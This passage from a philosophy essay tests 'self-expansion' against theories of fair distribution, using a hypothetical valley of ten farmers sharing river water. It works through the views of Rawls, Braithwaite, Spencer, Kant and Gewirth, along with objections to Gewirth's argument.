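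General egoism fails to rank rival claims. If Ada and Ben both ought to win the post of water-master, it gives neither claim priority, and Rawls concluded that "force and cunning" then determine the outcome.

Two of the other conditions also pose problems for self-expansion. Universality excludes principles that are self-defeating when everyone acts on them, and the contest for the river left each farmer with 1 unit instead of 10. Publicity is a problem for a farmer who would rather keep her principle secret. But the ordering condition covers cases that these two miss. When Ada and Ben both want the last place on a hydrology course, neither would gain if both held back, and each may know the other's principle, but they still have no ranking of their claims.

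A self-expansionist could answer that a fight also produces a ranking of claims, since somebody wins. Rawls considered this answer in the case of trial by combat and replied that people accept principles of right to avoid settling claims by force. A proper ranking has to depend on relevant facts about people and their situation, not on their ability to intimidate others.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

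For the same reason, Rawls refused to count "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice. He was criticizing the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other if they play at once. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

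Rawls changed the instruments to show what is wrong with this reasoning. In his version, Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. By the same reasoning, it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. In the valley, the advantage would go to whichever farmer minded a ruined canal least. Rawls thought the method was wrong to take people's preferences and circumstances as given, because a fair bargain needs a morally acceptable starting point.

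Rawls conceded that egoism is logically consistent. He defended his five conditions as suited to the task of adjusting people's claims on one another, not as following from the meaning of morality, so someone with no interest in that task can reject them without contradicting herself. In his theory, general egoism is the "no-agreement point", what people are left with if they can't agree on anything better. For the ten farmers, this could be the contest in which each keeps 1 unit.

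### Spencer's law of equal freedom

In *Social Statics* (1851), the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that the value of growth itself implies a limit on it. He believed that God wills human happiness and that people become happy by exercising their faculties, which requires liberty. He concluded that since everyone has faculties to exercise, each person's liberty must stop where it would reduce the like liberty of others. Within that limit, he wanted us "freely to expand our natures in all directions" until we felt the true bounds.

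Whether this gives the farmers equal shares depends on what they are equally free to do. If freedom means control over water, each farmer gets 10 units. Shares of 5 units would also be equal, but Spencer's first principle, quoted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Social Statics (1851)*, gives everyone the *fullest* liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Ada's better soil doesn't increase her share, though she may buy water from anyone willing to sell.

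But all ten would also be equally free if each could take any water that reached their gate. Ada, whose field is upstream, could then empty the river before Ben could use his equal freedom. Under a later formula of Spencer's, quoted by the economics website Econlib, people may do what they will if they don't infringe anyone's equal freedom. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the farmers can't tell whether Ada has infringed Ben's freedom until they know what each person's freedom includes.

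Spencer opposed enforcing any limits beyond the law of equal freedom, because whoever enforced them would have to claim more freedom than the people they restrained, and so would break that law. The law would therefore protect the bedridden farmer Carl's water, but nobody could force Ada to bring him food.

Spencer derived this law from the premise that God wants everyone to be happy, not from one person's wish to grow, so other people counted from the beginning. He also called the instinct to claim one's own rights "purely selfish" and thought people needed sympathy, as Adam Smith had described it, to perceive the rights of others.

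### Kant's principle of right

Kant's universal principle of right is similar, but it doesn't depend on happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Freedom here means not being constrained by another person's choice. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer connects the principle to the fact that people have bodies and live on a finite surface, so they can't avoid affecting one another.

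The principle governs how people treat each other and leaves their purposes to them. Ada may buy Ben's water if he freely agrees to sell, whether she wants it for power or for the salmon. She may not seize it, however strong she is. If her guards keep Ben from water that is rightfully his, the state may remove them, which Kant called "hindering a hindrance to freedom". She also may not prune his trees without his permission, even if she does it well. Kant thought a ruler who imposes an idea of happiness on citizens treats them like children, so the valley's government may not make Ben pursue growth when he would rather have a small orchard.

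None of this determines how much water is rightfully Ben's. The equality Kant required is equality before the law, which he considered compatible with unequal possessions. Ada could own 91 units and the other nine people 1 unit each, and all ten could still have the same right to go to court. Kant also required every office to be open to all, so Ada can't inherit the post of water-master. And he required every law to be one that the united will of the whole people could have produced, which probably excludes a law giving her family the river for ever. These requirements still allow many unequal divisions.

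Inequality could also become hard to reverse. Kant denied the vote to people who were not economically self-sufficient, although he thought they should be able to work their way up to full citizenship. If the other nine farmers came to depend on Ada for their living, they could lose their say in the law that divides the water.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's field

Rawls tried to settle the division by limiting what people know when they choose their rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his thought experiment, in which representatives of free and equal citizens agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents, social position or aims in life. Ada doesn't know that she owns the dam, so she can't use it to bargain. She also doesn't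 know whether she wants to expand her life or spend long evenings with her children, so she has a reason to reject a duty to grow.

Rawls argued that people in this situation would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. Philosophers call this last requirement the difference principle.

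Suppose again that a unit of water yields two crops on Ada's land and one on anyone else's. The farmers could arrange things in several ways.

| Arrangement | Ada's crops | Crops for each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada takes all the water and keeps every crop | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Equal water, no trade | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Ada farms all the water and everyone shares equally | 20 | 20 | 200 |
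| Ada farms all the water and keeps 38 crops | 38 | 18 | 200 |

If Ada is willing to do the extra farming for no extra reward, the difference principle favours equal sharing, with 20 crops each. If she will do it only for 38 crops, the principle allows her to keep 38, because the others then get 18 each instead of the 10 they would get with equal water. If she refuses to work for fewer than 100, the others get about 11 each, which is still more than they would get with equal water. The veil prevents her from using the dam as a threat when the farmers choose their principles, but she can still raise her share afterwards by refusing to work for less.

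The answer also depends on what the farmers measure, because they can give each other crops but not skill. If water produced only skill, at the same rates, the best division for the least skilled would give Ada about 5.3 units of water and everyone else 10.5, so that all ten grow by the same amount. Rawls compared people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity, so he wasn't committed to giving more water to those who grow least from it.

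In an earlier article, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) had proposed a less demanding rule, under which an inequality is acceptable only if everyone can expect to gain from it. He compared the resulting restrictions to those a person would keep in mind when designing a practice in which an enemy would assign him his place. He considered only social practices, such as markets and systems of property. Under fair practices of this kind, Ada could still devote her life to growing as far as the rules allow.

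Outside the thought experiment, she knows that she owns the dam, and she may want to know why she should reason as if she didn't. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, so that no one can dominate the rest. An agent strong enough to do so might agree that the veil is a fair way to choose rules and still not care about fairness.

### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth believed that he could give even this agent a reason, starting from her own wish to succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument, which he first developed in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Applied to Ada, it runs:

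1. Ada acts for purposes that she considers worth achieving.
2. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom and well-being to achieve them. She must therefore regard these as necessary goods and accept "I must have freedom and well-being."
3. She must then hold that other people ought not to interfere with her having them.
4. This amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. Her sufficient ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must grant that every agent has the same right.

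Gewirth defined freedom as control over one's behaviour through unforced choice. He divided well-being into three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and food. The next level is what people need to keep their present abilities, such as protection from theft and broken promises. The highest level, which he called additive, is what they need to expand their abilities, such as education and income. His agents therefore claim a right to growth, among other things.

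Someone might accept step 4 and still deny step 5 by claiming that she has rights because of her strength or talent. In a reply to critics appended to his later essay *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth answered that she would then have to accept losing her rights if she lost her strength. She can't accept that, because she needs freedom and well-being as long as she acts at all. He granted that people differ in their abilities but held that being an agent with purposes does not come in degrees. Ada's guards therefore don't give her a greater right than Ben has.

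### From "I need" to "I have a right"

The move from step 2 to step 4 is more doubtful. Gewirth defended it by supposing that Ada denies having the right. She must then accept that other people may interfere with her freedom and well-being, and therefore that she may be left without both. But she has already accepted that she must have both, so she contradicts herself.

The main objection is that these judgments conflict only if Ada's "must" places a requirement on Ben as well as on her. A chess player may have to keep her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Ada can likewise do all she can to keep her water while granting that Ben does nothing wrong by trying to take it. Gewirth could answer that people can give up chess but can't give up acting. That makes Ada's reason inescapable for her, but it doesn't give Ben the same reason to let her keep the water.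 If she universalizes only what she has accepted so far, she arrives at "Every agent must pursue its own freedom and well-being", which is close to the universal version of self-expansion.

The philosopher Martin Golding raised a related objection. He didn't understand what a right based purely on self-interest could be, and he thought amoralists would neither claim rights nor deny having them, because they don't use the word "rights". Gewirth replied that rights can have different grounds, with legal rights based on legal grounds and prudential rights based on what the agent needs. He added that people can claim rights without prior agreement, as slaves did against their masters.

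He also argued that even an amoralist can't avoid the word "ought". Suppose something threatens the amoralist's life and only one action will save him. Gewirth took him through these steps:

- I ought to do it.
- So I ought to be free to do it.
- So other people ought not to stop me.

The example of slavery shows that people can claim rights that those in power don't recognize. But a slave who claims freedom usually thinks his master is wronging him, which is already a moral complaint. The argument about the amoralist depends on an ambiguity in "I ought to be free to do it." If this means that he ought to keep himself free, he can accept it, but nothing follows about anyone else. If it means that other people ought to leave him free, he has no reason yet to accept it. Gewirth seems to need to assume that one agent's needs make demands on other agents, which a determined egoist doubts.

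In *A Brief Rejoinder*, Gewirth (1985) rejected Alasdair MacIntyre's suggestion that the kind of agent Gewirth described belongs only to modern individualistic society. He thought everyone who acts for a purpose is such an agent. But the objection about Ada's "must" doesn't depend on when or where she lives. A more recent defence, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, argues that MacIntyre and Bernard Williams both misrepresented Gewirth's argument.

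### What Gewirth's rights would give the farmers

If the argument succeeded, it would give the farmers more guidance than Kant's principle does. When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever people need most in order to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who can save a drowning child only by ruining his own clothes. He has a duty to save the child, because life matters more to successful action than property.

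Suppose each farmer needs 4 units of water to survive and another 4 to keep the farm going, and can use anything more to expand. In a normal season, survival and upkeep take 80 of the 100 units. The farmers may use the remaining 20 for growth, but the rule doesn't determine whether to divide them equally or give them to whoever would learn most. If a drought cuts the river to 60 units, 40 keep everyone alive and the other 20 go toward maintaining the farms, so Ada may not use any water to expand.

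If there is enough water for only one of two people, the rule doesn't determine who should get it, since both need it equally. Gewirth required people to help others only when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves, so neither has a duty to give up the water.

In *Self-Fulfillment* (1998), Gewirth described an ideal he called capacity-fulfilment, which is close to self-expansion. It means making the best of oneself within the limits set by everyone's rights. Someone who rejects his proof can still adopt this ideal, but needs another reason to accept the limits.

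### Where the limits could come from

A defender of self-expansion would gain most by deriving fairness from growth, because she would then need no other basic value. Gewirth tried to do this by logic. Hobbes's laws of nature and Gauthier's constrained maximization rely on the benefits of cooperation, so they give Ada little reason to spare people who can neither help nor hurt her. If Gewirth's step from needing something to having a right to it fails, Ada's wish to grow does not protect Carl.

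Critics can instead treat fairness as part of what morality means. In his 1958 article, Rawls held that having a morality at least implies accepting principles that apply impartially to oneself and others and may limit the pursuit of one's own interests. He remarked that a man whose moral judgments always matched his interests "could be suspected of having no morality at all". On this view, "grow as far as you can" is not yet a moral principle. But Ada can stop calling her principle moral and still follow it. Rawls was more cautious in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that a definition by itself can't settle any fundamental question.

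Fairness may also be a value in its own right. If so, Ada should leave Ben a share because he has a claim to it, whether or not this helps her grow. This is the most natural explanation of why she shouldn't rob Carl. But it also means that growth isn't the only value, so she has to know which one takes priority when the two conflict.

Rawls's list of theories of justice includes several that combine values in this way. Some maximize average happiness but guarantee everyone a minimum, while others weigh total happiness against equality. A similar theory of growth might maximize the valley's total while guaranteeing each farmer 8 units of water. With the soils in the table, the other nine farmers would together get 72 units and Ada would get 28. If each crop counts as a unit of growth, the total would be 128 instead of 200. People who weigh the two values could reasonably disagree about whether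 the guarantee is worth losing 72 units of growth.

### Whether needing a separate principle is a defect

A defender of self-expansion can also reply that most theories of what is good need a separate principle of distribution, so self-expansion is no worse off for needing one. Even if happiness is the only good, that doesn't settle whether people should share it equally or make the total as large as possible. Rawls argued in 1958 that classical utilitarianism couldn't account for fairness, and his main change was to stop people from justifying losses to some by larger gains to others. Gewirth similarly complained that utilitarianism can justify rights only by accident, but neither criticism implies that happiness isn't good.

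This is a good defence of the claim that growth is valuable, and of the total version, which has much the same trouble with distribution as utilitarianism. It is a weaker defence of the universal version, because once Ada accepts a fair share as a limit, she is no longer trying to grow as far as she can.

The added principle is also needed more often here than it would be in a theory with more modest aims. Farmers who must expand as far as they can need a rule for allocating every unit of the river's water, while farmers content with modest shares would rarely need one. Each expanding farmer also has a reason to argue for whichever rule gives them the most.
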